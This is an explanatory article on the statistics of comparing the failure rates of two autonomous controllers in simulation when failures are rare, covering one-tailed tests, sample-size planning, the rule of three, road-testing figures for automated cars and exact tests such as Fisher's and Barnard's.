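# Testing whether one autonomous controller fails less often than another when simulated failures are rare

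## The comparison and why rare failures make it hard

An autonomous controller is software that drives a car, flies an aircraft or moves a robot without a person at the controls. Engineers usually test whether a new controller is safer than the old one by running both many times in simulation and comparing their failure counts. This is routine when controllers fail often. When they fail once in a thousand runs or less, both counts are tiny and chance can easily reverse their order. Statisticians offer several competing methods for deciding between the controllers. The simplest is a one-tailed test of two proportions with enough runs. Others compute exact probabilities, let the engineer stop early, deliberately simulate dangerous conditions, or give a probability that the new controller is safer.

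Published practice is often less rigorous than any of these. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), which examines how researchers test driving software, found studies that report a failure rate with no statistical indicator of its validity.

### Runs, failures and hypotheses

A run is one simulated episode. The simulator draws starting conditions, such as the shape of a track, and the controller acts until the episode ends. A fixed rule then scores the outcome as failure or no failure. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) scored two kinds of simulated agent this way in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*. A driving agent failed if it hit a wall, and a humanoid failed if it fell over.

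Because conditions change from run to run, each controller has a failure probability, the chance that a new run ends in failure. This probability is $p_A$ for the old controller (the baseline) and $p_B$ for the new one (the candidate). The engineer can't observe either probability and has to infer the rate ratio $r = p_B/p_A$ from failure counts. The ratio is 0.5 if the candidate fails half as often as the baseline and 1 if they fail equally often.

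Suppose from here on that the baseline truly fails once in 1,000 runs and the candidate once in 2,000, so $r = 0.5$. Uesato and colleagues tested five driving agents with similar failure rates. Random testing needed on average between 200 and 2,700 episodes to produce one crash, with a median of 1,000. For the humanoid, the median was 110,000.

The test sets two statements against each other:

- Null hypothesis: $p_B \ge p_A$. The candidate is no safer than the baseline, and may be worse.
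- Alternative hypothesis: $p_B < p_A$. The candidate is safer.

*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) uses the same pair of hypotheses to compare learned robot controllers, but states them in terms of success rates. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) calls the null the "skeptic" and the alternative the "desired result". The burden of proof falls on the candidate, so the engineer keeps the baseline unless the counts are strong evidence against the null.

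### Why one tail

A one-tailed test can reach only one finding, here that the candidate fails less often. *How do you design randomised trials for smaller populations?* (Parmar, Sydes and Morris, 2016) gives the reasoning for such a test in medicine. Doctors do not adopt a new treatment if it does harm or has no effect, so telling the two apart does not change their decision. The same reasoning applies to an engineer deciding whether to replace a controller.

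A one-sided test cannot show that the candidate is worse. If the candidate fails 12 times and the baseline twice, the result is "not shown safer", the same as for a tie. *When should we use one-tailed hypothesis testing?* (2010) says researchers should use such a test only if they can explain why they would treat a large difference in the wrong direction the same as an insignificant one in the right direction. An engineer can easily explain this when the baseline stays in service by default, but it is much harder when the candidate is already on the road and would have to be recalled if it were worse. An engineer who wants to be able to show either result can plan a second test in the opposite direction alongside the main one, as Snyder and colleagues did in 2025.

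People disagree about whether a one-tailed test makes significance too easy to reach. A two-tailed test at the 5% level allots 2.5% to each direction, while a one-tailed test puts all 5% on the direction of interest, which makes a real improvement easier to detect. Hales (2024) argues in *One-tailed tests* that a one-tailed test registered in advance has more power than a two-tailed one and produces false positives at the same rate. That is right if one counts false positives in both directions. But only false claims of improvement put a bad controller into service, and their rate doubles from 2.5% to 5%. In a bone-cancer trial that Parmar and colleagues rework as an example, switching from two tails to one cuts the planned recruitment from 820 patients to 646, and part of the reduction comes from accepting that extra risk. An engineer who does not want the risk can run the one-tailed test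 at 2.5%.

The direction of the test has to be fixed before the first run. UCLA's *What are the differences between one-tailed and two-tailed tests?* calls it inappropriate to switch to a one-tailed test after a two-tailed test has failed to reject the null hypothesis, however close the result was to significance.

### What the counts look like

If runs are independent, the number of failures $X$ in $n$ runs follows the binomial distribution:

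$$P(X=k)=\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

Its mean is $np$. When $p$ is small and $n$ large, the simpler Poisson distribution gives almost the same answers and depends only on that mean, $\lambda = np$:

$$P(X=k)\approx\frac{\lambda^k e^{-\lambda}}{k!}$$

The case $k=0$ shows where the exponential comes from, since $(1-p)^n$ is very close to $e^{-np}$ for small $p$. This analysis assumes that conditions are drawn separately for each controller; running both through the same scenarios requires a different test.

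With 1,000 runs each, the baseline averages one failure and the candidate half a failure. The Poisson formula gives these chances:

| Failures in 1,000 runs | Baseline (1 in 1,000) | Candidate (1 in 2,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.368 | 0.607 |
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.303 |
| 2 | 0.184 | 0.076 |
| 3 or more | 0.080 | 0.014 |

The probability that neither controller fails is 0.368 × 0.607, or about 22%. The candidate has fewer failures than the baseline in 47% of comparisons, the same number in 35%, and more in 18%. So a controller that is twice as safe looks safer less than half the time. The standard deviation of a Poisson count is the square root of its mean, so the difference between the two counts has a standard deviation of about 1.2 failures, more than twice the expected difference of 0.5.

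### Two errors, and what they cost

An engineer can install a candidate that is no safer (a false positive, or Type I error) or reject one that is safer (a false negative, or Type II error). The usual approach, due to Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, caps the chance of a false positive and then looks for the test with the fewest false negatives under that cap. The cap is the significance level, alpha, and by convention it is often 5%. Power is the chance that the test detects a real improvement of a stated size. The size must be stated because a test that usually detects a halving of the failure rate may almost never detect a 5% reduction.

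A crude rule for the running example is to adopt the candidate if it fails at least three fewer times than the baseline in 1,000 runs each. If both controllers have a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000, this rule leads to wrongly adopting the candidate 3.7% of the time, which is below an alpha of 5%. But the null hypothesis also includes the case where both have a true failure rate of 1 in 200. The counts are then larger and vary more, and the error rate rises to 21%. Because an engineer does not know the true failure rates, Snyder and colleagues define the Type I error rate as the highest rate for any pair of failure probabilities allowed by the null hypothesis.

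The rule's low power is a bigger problem than its validity. When the baseline fails in 1 in 1,000 runs and the candidate in 1 in 2,000, the rule detects the improvement only 5.5% of the time. Adopting the candidate at random 5% of the time would do nearly as well and require no simulation. Power rises with the number of runs, and the sample-size formula for two proportions gives the number needed for a chosen power.

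The test rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is no greater than alpha. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as favourable to the candidate as the one the engineer got, computed as if the null hypothesis and every other assumption of the test were true. If the baseline fails once and the candidate never fails, the p-value is at least 0.35, because two controllers that both fail once in 1,000 runs would produce at least one fewer failure for the candidate in 35% of comparisons. That is far too high to reject the null hypothesis at an alpha of 5%.

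The p-value of 0.35 was calculated by assuming the null hypothesis that the candidate is no safer, so it cannot also be the probability that this hypothesis is true. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) list this misreading first among 25 in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. They also insist on distinguishing alpha, which is set when the test is designed, from the p-value, which is computed from the data. A small p-value may also result from a violated assumption instead of a safer controller, as when an engineer tries ten candidates and reports only the best comparison.

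### When nobody fails

In the running example a double blank, no failures for either controller, turns up in more than a fifth of comparisons. A blank does carry some information about each controller taken singly. Ask how high the failure probability could be while still leaving a 5% chance of a clean record:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{2.996}{n}$$

Rounding up gives the rule of three: if there are no failures in $n$ runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is about $3/n$. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, presented this approximation, for $n$ above 30, to surgeons who were reporting operations with no complications. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the exact form for small medical studies and warn against inferring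 that a treatment is harmless because no harm was observed.

The same arithmetic now appears in the evaluation of AI systems. *R-BED* (2026) lists 29, 299 and 2,995 failure-free trials as enough to bound a failure rate below 0.10, 0.01 and 0.001 at 95% confidence. *CORE-RL* (2026) applies the rule to a simulated robot under a learned controller. It uses 90% confidence, which reduces the 3 in the rule to about 2.3, and finds that about 45 failure-free episodes are enough to bound the failure rate below 5%.

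After 1,000 runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.003, which is three times the baseline's true rate and six times the candidate's. Getting the bound below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 runs without a failure, and a candidate that fails once in 2,000 runs has only a 22% chance of completing that many.

If neither controller fails in $n$ simulated runs each, the result gives no evidence about which is safer. The probability of this result is $(1-p_A)^n(1-p_B)^n$, where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the controllers' failure rates per run, and swapping the two rates leaves it unchanged. For example, suppose one controller has a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and the other 1 in 2,000. With 1,000 runs each, 22% of comparisons would produce no failures, whether the candidate or the baseline is the safer one. Telling these two cases apart requires more runs or information from outside the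 experiment.

### "Not shown safer" is not "equally safe"

A non-significant result does not show that the two controllers fail equally often. In the running example, the candidate halves the failure rate, but the crude rule misses this improvement more than 94% of the time. According to *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, researchers across the life and natural sciences persistently make the mistake of summarizing non-significant results as "no difference".

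Showing that two controllers are about equally safe requires its own evidence. Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, points out that an ordinary p-value can count against the null hypothesis but never for it, and recommends the equivalence test, among other tools. The engineer sets in advance the largest difference that would not matter, then tests whether the data rule out anything larger. Rare failures make this hard too. If each controller completes 1,000 runs without a failure, the candidate could still be worse by as much as 3 failures per 1,000. That is three times the baseline's entire failure rate, a difference hardly anyone would call negligible.

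Myers and Saigol (2020) faced the same gap when drafting rules for approving automated vehicles in *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems*. They used a limit of one severe outcome in 10 million tests, based on the rate of fatal crashes in the UK. For a hypothetical set of 10 million simulated runs, they tested two opposed hypotheses at the 5% level. Rejecting the hypothesis that the vehicle fails at the limit or more often would show that it is safe enough. Rejecting the hypothesis that it fails at the limit or less often would show that it is too dangerous.

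With no collisions, the p-value against the first hypothesis is 0.37, so even a perfect record over 10 million runs does not demonstrate safety. Two collisions, double the permitted rate, do not reject the second hypothesis either. Myers and Saigol conclude that any count from 0 to 2 rejects neither hypothesis, but their p-value for two collisions, 0.18, is the probability of exactly two. The probability of two or more is 0.26, and the probability of three or more is 0.08, so a count of 3 also rejects neither. Within this range, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. A regulator who presumes the vehicle safe would pass it even with three collisions, while one who presumes it dangerous would fail it even with none. By the rule of three, the stricter regulator would require 30 million runs without a collision.

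Myers and Saigol only had to clear a fixed limit. Demonstrating an improvement takes far more testing. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report on road testing, Kalra and Paddock calculated that automated cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers, and 11 billion miles to show that they are 20% better. *The State of Modeling, Simulation, and Data Utilization within Industry* (2019) tabulates these figures. Even the larger figure treats the human rate as a known constant. An engineer comparing two controllers has to estimate both rates, and chance affects the baseline's failure count as much as the candidate's.

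## Running enough simulations for a two-proportion test

The simplest method is to use the two-proportion test taught in introductory courses and run the simulator until both failure counts are large enough for the test to work. The best argument for this method is that simulated runs are faster and less expensive than road miles. The running example needs about 37,000 runs of each controller. If a run takes one minute of computing, the runs for both controllers take roughly 1,230 hours on one machine, or a little over 12 hours on a hundred.

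The engineer needs only the two failure counts and the number of runs to apply the test. It doesn't require a prior opinion about either controller or a theory about which conditions are dangerous, and a sceptical colleague can check the result on a pocket calculator. Once both counts reach the dozens, exact and Bayesian methods usually lead to the same decision as this test, so the choice of method matters less.

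### The pooled z statistic

Let $x_A$ and $x_B$ be the number of failures of the baseline and the candidate in $n$ runs each. The observed failure proportions are $\hat p_A = x_A/n$ and $\hat p_B = x_B/n$, and a positive difference $\hat p_A - \hat p_B$ favours the candidate. The test compares this difference with how much it would vary by chance alone.

The proportion of failures in $n$ independent runs has variance $p(1-p)/n$, where $p$ is the failure probability. Variances of independent quantities add, so if both controllers have the same $p$ and are each run $n$ times, the difference between their proportions has variance $2p(1-p)/n$. The test assumes equal failure rates because a large difference in the candidate's favour would be even less likely if the candidate were worse than the baseline, which the null hypothesis also allows.

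The engineer does not know $p$ and has to estimate it. LibreTexts' *Testing For Two Proportions* explains the usual choice: if the two groups have the same true proportion, the best estimate of it combines both samples. With equal numbers of runs, this pooled proportion is $\hat p = (x_A+x_B)/2n$. Dividing the difference by its estimated standard deviation (its standard error) gives the test statistic:

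$$z=\frac{\hat p_A-\hat p_B}{\sqrt{2\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}}=\frac{x_A-x_B}{\sqrt{(x_A+x_B)(1-\hat p)}}\approx\frac{x_A-x_B}{\sqrt{x_A+x_B}}$$

The last step drops the factor $1-\hat p$, which changes $z$ by less than 0.1% when the controllers fail at most once in 1,000 runs. The resulting formula depends only on the two failure counts, not on the number of runs.

At an alpha of 5%, the one-tailed test rejects the null hypothesis when $z$ is at least 1.645, the value that a standard normal variable exceeds 5% of the time. Suppose that in 37,000 runs each, the baseline fails 37 times and the candidate fails 19 times. Then $z = 18/\sqrt{56} = 2.41$, the p-value is about 0.008, and the engineer can conclude that the candidate is safer.

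That conclusion is only that $r$ is below 1. To see how much safer the candidate might be, the engineer can bound $r$. The logarithm of the observed ratio, 19/37, has a standard error of about $\sqrt{1/19+1/37} = 0.28$, which gives a one-sided 95% upper bound on $r$ of 0.82. The counts therefore support a reduction of at least 18%, although the best single estimate is close to half.

All of this assumes that the difference in failure rates follows a bell curve, which small counts do not justify. When one controller fails once and the other never fails, the formula gives a p-value of 0.16, less than half the 0.35 from the Poisson distribution. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) uses the same approximation to compare near-miss rates on the road and in simulation, and warns that it is unreliable when failures are rare.

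### How many runs to plan

The planning calculation starts from the improvement that the engineer wants to be able to detect. The baseline should fail $np_A$ times and the candidate $rnp_A$ times, so the expected difference is $np_A(1-r)$. A Poisson count has a variance equal to its mean, which makes the variance of the difference $np_A(1+r)$. The expected value of $z$ is therefore about

$$\sqrt{np_A}\;\frac{1-r}{\sqrt{1+r}}$$

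and the value in any one experiment scatters around this with a standard deviation of roughly 1.

If the expected value were exactly 1.645, about half of all experiments would fall short of the threshold and the power would be only 50%. More power needs a margin. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which plans repeated tests of AI agents in this way, states the condition: the expected statistic must exceed the critical value by at least $z_\beta$ standard errors. Here $z_\beta$ is the point below which a bell curve lies with a probability equal to the desired power, 0.842 for a power of 80%. Written as a formula for power, with $\Phi$ for the cumulative bell curve, the condition is

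$$\text{power}\approx\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{np_A}\;\frac{1-r}{\sqrt{1+r}}-z_\alpha\right)$$

and solving for $n$ gives the planning rule:

$$n=\frac{(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2\,(1+r)}{p_A\,(1-r)^2}$$

For the running example, $(1.645+0.842)^2$ is 6.18 and $(1+r)/(1-r)^2$ is 6. Their product is 37.1, and dividing by $p_A = 0.001$ gives about 37,100 runs of each controller. On average the baseline will fail 37 times in those runs and the candidate 18.5 times.

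Many textbook versions of the rule look more complicated because they use two standard errors, one for the null hypothesis and one for the alternative. OriginLab's *Algorithms (PSS: Two-Sample Poisson Rate Test)*, the documentation for a statistics program, gives such a formula, with a pooled rate for the null hypothesis and separate rates for the alternative. When both controllers get the same number of runs and failures are rare, the two standard errors are equal, so the rule needs only one.

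Published tables provide a check on the figure. For Poisson rates of 0.001 and 0.002, with the same alpha and power, *SSiz2Counts Tab* lists between 17,158 and 19,637 observations per group, depending on which of three methods the planner uses. Halving both rates doubles these numbers, so the running example would need between about 34,300 and 39,300 runs per controller. The conditional test, which uses exact probabilities, gives the highest figure. *Sample Size Determination for Comparing Two Poisson Rates* explains that the conditional method guarantees the planned power but uses a larger sample than necessary, while the normal approximation needs a smaller sample and usually comes close to the planned power but doesn't guarantee it. In this example, the conditional method needs about 6% more runs than the normal approximation.

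### Failures, not runs, set the power

In the power formula, $n$ and $p_A$ appear only as the product $np_A$, the number of times the baseline should fail. A million runs that produce two failures are worth no more to this test than a thousand runs that produce two failures. For an alpha of 5% and a power of 80%, the requirements are:

| Rate ratio $r$ | Expected baseline failures | Expected candidate failures | Runs each if the baseline fails 1 in 1,000 | Runs each if it fails 1 in 10,000 |
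|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8 | 0.8 | 8,400 | 84,000 |
| 0.5 | 37 | 18.5 | 37,100 | 371,000 |
| 0.8 | 278 | 223 | 278,000 | 2.8 million |
| 0.9 | 1,175 | 1,057 | 1.2 million | 11.7 million |

Large improvements take relatively few runs to demonstrate. If the candidate removes nine failures in ten, the test needs only enough runs to expect about eight baseline failures. That row is a rough estimate, because the candidate's expected number of failures is below one and the normal approximation is poor at such low counts. Small improvements take many more runs because the required number depends on the square of the gap $1-r$. Detecting a 10% reduction takes more than four times as many runs as detecting a 20% reduction.

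When failures are ten times rarer, the test needs ten times as many runs, so simulation eventually takes too long even if each run is quick. The simulated humanoids in the study by Uesato and colleagues had a median of 110,000 episodes per failure. Detecting a halving of that failure rate takes about 4.1 million runs of each controller, or eight weeks on the hundred machines at one minute per run. Myers and Saigol considered a limit of one severe outcome in 10 million tests, at which the same comparison would take those machines 14 years.

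Each improvement also means the next comparison needs more runs. If the engineer replaces a controller that fails once in 1,000 runs with one that fails once in 2,000, showing that a third controller halves the failure rate again takes 74,000 runs for each of the two controllers being compared. After ten such halvings, a comparison needs about a thousand times as many runs as the first.

### How power grows, with one tail or two

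The engineer may not be able to afford the planned number of runs, or may have runs to spare. For the running example, the power formula gives these values:

| Runs each | Expected failures, baseline and candidate | Most candidate failures that still reject the null | Power, one-tailed | Power, two-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 and 5 | 3 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| 20,000 | 20 and 10 | 10 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
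| 37,000 | 37 and 18.5 | 24 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 50,000 | 50 and 25 | 34 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| 100,000 | 100 and 50 | 78 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The third column assumes a one-tailed test and a baseline that fails exactly as often as expected. With 10,000 runs and ten baseline failures, the candidate has to fail three times or fewer to pass, an apparent reduction of at least 70% when the true reduction is 50%. With 100,000 runs, a candidate can pass with a much smaller apparent reduction. An engineer who runs many small comparisons and reports only the significant ones will therefore exaggerate the improvements.

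A two-tailed test at the 5% level raises the critical value from 1.645 to 1.960. Keeping the power at 80% then takes 27% more runs, about 47,100 of each controller. A one-tailed test at 2.5% needs the same number. The extra 10,000 runs per controller take about three more hours on the hundred machines, so the choice of tails matters much less here than in a clinical trial with a few hundred patients.

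Raising the power of the one-tailed test from 80% to 95% increases the requirement from 37,100 runs to 64,900. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* shows a similar increase on a much smaller scale: detecting a 2% improvement takes 9 runs per agent at 80% power and 15 at 95%. So few are enough because each of those runs yields a percentage score with a standard deviation of 1.5% between runs, while a run of a controller yields only a failure or no failure. For a test of this kind, the number of runs grows quadratically as the improvement gets smaller, not exponentially as the paper says.

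### Choosing the inputs

The planning rule requires values for $p_A$ and $r$ before the experiment, when the engineer knows neither. The engineer has to choose $r$, and it should be the smallest improvement that would justify replacing the baseline, not the improvement the design team hopes for. A team that plans for $r = 0.5$ but has built a controller with $r = 0.8$ will run 37,000 simulations with a power of about 23%, so it will probably fail to detect the improvement.

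The baseline's failure rate has to be estimated, and an overestimate leaves the test with too little power. If the baseline actually fails once in 2,000 runs and the candidate once in 4,000, then 37,000 runs each produce only half the expected failures, and the power falls from 80% to 54%. A short pilot does not help much. Five failures in 5,000 runs suggest a rate of 1 in 1,000, but a 95% confidence interval for the expected count extends from 1.6 to 11.7. The lower end would require 114,000 runs each and the upper end 16,000. Logs of earlier simulations with the baseline are usually a better guide because they contain more failures.

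The engineer also has to fix the number of runs in advance, choosing one that should give large counts, and must not keep adding runs until the difference is significant. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) points out, for road tests of automated driving, that extending a test pushes its false-positive rate above the stated level.

### One unknown rate or two

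Kalra and Paddock used the same logic in 2016 to plan road tests, with human drivers as the baseline. They calculated that showing a 20% lower fatality rate would take 11 billion miles, with an alpha of 5% and a power of 80%. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 518 years to cover that distance. Lowering the power to 50% reduces the distance to 5 billion miles, while showing a 5% improvement at 80% power would take 215 billion. Injuries and crashes are more frequent than deaths, so showing a 20% improvement would take only 161 million miles for injuries and 65 million for crashes.

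Their formula differs from the planning rule in one place. It has $r$ where the rule for two controllers has $1+r$:

$$n=\frac{(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2\,r}{p_A\,(1-r)^2}$$

The missing 1 is the chance variation in the baseline's count, which drops out when the human rate is taken as known. At $r = 0.8$, including it raises the variance of the comparison from 0.8 to 1.8 times the baseline's expected failures, a factor of 2.25. Each side then needs 25.5 billion miles, compared with 11.3 billion when only one side was tested, so the total is 4.5 times as large.

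The factor depends somewhat on the form of the test. Kalra and Paddock calculate all the chance variation from the candidate's lower rate. A planner who instead sets the critical value using the benchmark rate, as is normal when testing a null hypothesis, gets 13.2 billion miles for the known-benchmark case and a factor of 1.9.

Kalra and Paddock consider the human rate uncertain. One year of data gives only an estimate, many injuries and crashes go unreported, and the rate changes over time. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. They conclude that a two-sample test would be more appropriate and would need even more driving.

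If the engineer already has a million simulated runs of the baseline, its failure rate is almost as certain as a known benchmark, and the candidate needs only about 20,000 runs in the running example instead of 37,000. The old runs must come from the same simulator, with the same scoring rule and mix of conditions. Road data from Waymo, the robotaxi company, show the same effect. Its cars had 34 crashes with an airbag deployment in 71.1 million miles, 71% fewer per mile than human drivers. The difference would still be significant if the human figure came from only 10 million miles. Beyond 100 million human miles, the uncertainty hardly shrinks, because almost all of it comes from Waymo's 34 crashes.

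Some plans use a fixed limit instead of a second controller. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, uses power analysis to plan the number of test cases for an obstacle detector on trains. The limit is a failure probability $p_0$, and the tester expects the true rate to be about half of it. With a limit of 1 in 1,000, an alpha of 5% and a power of 80%, the formula gives about 16,100 test cases.

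That figure comes from a test in which Wiesbrock gives the two errors the opposite roles from those in a test of whether a candidate is safer. The null hypothesis is that the system is good, and alpha limits the chance of wrongly rejecting it. The conventional settings allow up to a 20% chance of the other error, accepting a system whose failure rate is at the limit. Putting the burden of proof back on the system, with a 5% chance of passing at the limit and an 80% chance of passing at half the limit, raises the requirement to about 20,100. Anyone who copies a sample-size formula should check which error would put a dangerous system into service.

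### The miles since 2016

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's self-driving cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo, which grew out of that project, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, about 200 times as many. That exceeds the 161 million miles that the 2016 calculation required to detect a 20% difference in injuries. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers in the same areas (0.67 compared with 3.77). In September 2026, it said this amounted to 841 fewer injury crashes.

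The two human rates measure different things. Kalra and Paddock used 0.77 reported injuries per million miles nationwide, whereas Waymo counts vehicles in injury crashes on city streets, gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, and corrects for the 32% of injury crashes that it assumes are never reported to the police. A higher baseline rate means more expected failures per mile, so a test on these streets needs fewer miles to reach a given power than the national rate would imply.

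An independent comparison found a difference in the same direction. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports a study covering roughly 50 million autonomous miles, with 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Over 50 million miles each, those rates come to 64 and 203 crashes, and the simple formula gives $z = 139/\sqrt{267} = 8.5$. With a difference that large, the main worry is the quality of the counts rather than chance. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) carried out the study, and its article *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that its researchers had to remove hundreds of redundant records from the crash reports that companies filed between 2021 and 2024.

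Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result on fatalities. At the national rate in the 2016 report, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even zero deaths would give a p-value of 0.052. The 11 billion miles needed to show a 20% improvement are about 42 times the distance driven so far.

The fleet totals also don't show whether one controller fails less often than another. Most of Waymo's safety research pools every software release, because splitting the miles would lower the statistical power. Suppose the company had driven all 271 million miles with two releases, half with each, and the older one had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, or about 91 in total. If the newer release cut that rate by 20%, the test would detect the improvement only 41% of the time. Detecting a 20% reduction with 80% power requires enough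 runs to produce 278 baseline failures, and the same number of runs for the candidate. In a simulator where the baseline fails once in 1,000 one-minute runs, a hundred machines could complete both sets in about four days.

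## Computing exact probabilities

An engineer who can't wait for dozens of failures needs a test whose error rate stays within its stated limit at any sample size. This is difficult because the chance of a wrong adoption can depend on the controllers' common failure rate, as it did under the crude rule, and the engineer doesn't know that rate. The two-proportion test uses an estimate of it, which works well only when the counts are large. Exact tests calculate probabilities directly from the binomial distribution and keep the error rate at or below alpha whatever the common rate is. Their supporters argue that a test advertised at 5% should never have an error rate above 5%, especially when an error puts a worse controller into service.

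### Fisher's test when failures are rare

Ronald Fisher's exact test treats the total number of failures, $K$, as fixed and uses only how those failures divide between the controllers. Frank Yates published the method in *Contingency Tables* in 1934, after Fisher suggested it to him.

Suppose both controllers have the same failure probability $p$ and $n$ runs each. Keer (2023), in *Hypothesis Testing in Contingency Tables*, shows why $p$ drops out. The probability of any particular split of $K$ failures contains the factor $p^K(1-p)^{2n-K}$, and so does the probability of getting $K$ failures in total. Dividing the first by the second cancels the factor and leaves the hypergeometric distribution for the candidate's failures:

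$$P(X_B=x \mid K)=\frac{\binom{n}{x}\binom{n}{K-x}}{\binom{2n}{K}}$$

The calculation is simpler when failures are rare. Yates (1984), in *Tests of Significance for 2 × 2 Contingency Tables*, notes that the distribution tends to a binomial as the number of runs grows and $K$ stays fixed. If the two controllers have the same number of runs and the same failure rate, each failure is then equally likely to come from either one, and the candidate's number of failures follows Binomial($K$, 1/2). As in the two-proportion test, equal failure rates are the worst case that the null hypothesis allows.

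Suppose the baseline fails 12 times and the candidate 4 times in 10,000 runs each. The p-value is the chance of at most 4 heads in 16 tosses:

$$p=\frac{1+16+120+560+1820}{2^{16}}=\frac{2517}{65536}=0.038$$

The candidate passes at 5%. The table gives the fewest baseline failures that allow it to pass for each number of its own failures:

| Candidate failures | Baseline failures needed at 5% | p-value at that count | Baseline failures needed at 1% |
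|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.031 | 7 |
| 1 | 7 | 0.035 | 10 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.033 | 12 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.046 | 14 |
| 4 | 12 | 0.038 | 15 |

A shutout of $K$ to 0 has a p-value of $1/2^K$, which gives the first row. A 4 to 0 result has a p-value of 0.0625, slightly too high to reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level, and a 6 to 0 result has a p-value of 0.016, too high for the 1% level. With fewer than five failures in total, no split can reject at the 5% level. In the running example, 1,000 runs of each controller produce five or more failures in total only 1.9% of the time, so the engineer could discard the other 98% of comparisons after seeing only the total.

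The coin-flip calculation also gives an upper bound on $r$, the ratio of the candidate's failure rate to the other controller's. Each failure belongs to the candidate with probability $r/(1+r)$, and the probability of 4 or fewer out of 16 is exactly 5% when $r$ is 0.94. The engineer can therefore claim, at 95% confidence, a reduction of at least 6%, although the observed counts of 4 and 12 give an estimated reduction of two-thirds.

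If the controllers have different numbers of runs, the coin is biased. At the boundary of the null hypothesis the candidate's share follows

$$X_B \mid K \sim \text{Binomial}\!\left(K,\ \frac{n_B}{n_A+n_B}\right)$$

If both controllers fail equally often and the candidate has three times as many runs as the baseline, each failure has a three-quarters chance of being the candidate's. Three baseline failures and no candidate failures then give $p = (1/4)^3 = 0.016$. If the baseline has three times as many runs instead, a candidate with no failures needs 11 baseline failures to get $p$ below 0.05, because 10 give $p = (3/4)^{10} = 0.056$. When both controllers face the same scenarios, McNemar's test replaces Fisher's.

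### Why the real error rate is below 5%

Failure counts are whole numbers, so the test's error rate is usually below the 5% limit. With 16 failures in total, adopting the candidate if it has 4 or fewer of them gives an error rate of 3.8%. Raising the cutoff to 5 would give 10.5%, so the cutoff has to be 4. The error rate is also below the limit at every other total, and totals below five produce no false positives. The overall error rate is an average of the rates at each total, none of which exceeds 5%, and Keer uses this to prove that the guarantee holds. The average is usually well under the limit. If both controllers fail once in 1,000 runs, the test wrongly adopts the candidate 3.2% of the time with 10,000 runs each and 0.14% of the time with 1,000.

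The statistician Joseph Berkson criticized the test for this in 1978. Yates reproduces his figures for the case where both groups have a true probability of one-half. In that case, a nominal 5% test has an actual error rate of 1.1% with 5 observations per group and 4.0% with 200.

A test that produces fewer false positives than permitted also misses more real improvements. In the running example, with 10,000 runs per controller, Fisher's test detects the halved failure rate 28% of the time.

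Randomising the decision is one way to use the full allowance. With 11 failures against 5, the engineer would adopt the candidate with a probability of 17%, which brings the error rate for a total of 16 failures to exactly 5%. The randomised test has the best power among unbiased tests, meaning tests that are never more likely to reject a true null hypothesis than a false one. Keer considers it unacceptable in practice because a random event unrelated to the experiment would decide the conclusion. A safety board is unlikely to accept it either.

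### Barnard's and Boschloo's tests

In *A New Test for 2 × 2 Tables* (1945), George Barnard proposed recovering the lost power by letting the total number of failures vary, which started a dispute that was still going decades later. Yates illustrates the idea with three observations in each group. Applied to controllers, suppose the baseline fails all three of its runs and the candidate fails none. Given three failures in total, there are 20 equally likely ways to place them among the six runs, so Fisher's p-value is 1/20. If the total isn't fixed and both controllers fail with probability $p$, the probability of this result is $p^3(1-p)^3$. Its maximum is 1/64, at $p=1/2$, so Barnard's p-value is 0.016 instead of 0.05.

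Tests of this kind are called unconditional, and all of them follow the same procedure:

1. List every possible pair of failure counts, $(n+1)^2$ of them with equal runs.
2. Order the pairs from the strongest evidence against the null hypothesis to the weakest.
3. For a given common failure rate $p$, add up the probabilities of the observed pair and every pair ranked at least as strong.
4. Repeat the sum for every $p$ from 0 to 1 and report the largest total as the p-value.

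Step 4 provides the guarantee, since the true rate can't be worse than the worst rate. Step 2 doesn't fix how to order the pairs. Barnard (1947), in *Significance Tests for 2X2 Tables*, pointed out that they have no clear-cut order and built one from three criteria. Convexity ranks a pair higher if it has more baseline failures, or fewer candidate failures, and is otherwise the same. Symmetry gives equal rank to pairs that mirror each other when failures and non-failures are swapped. The third criterion makes the rejection region as large as possible by adding, at each step, the pair that raises the worst-case sum the least.

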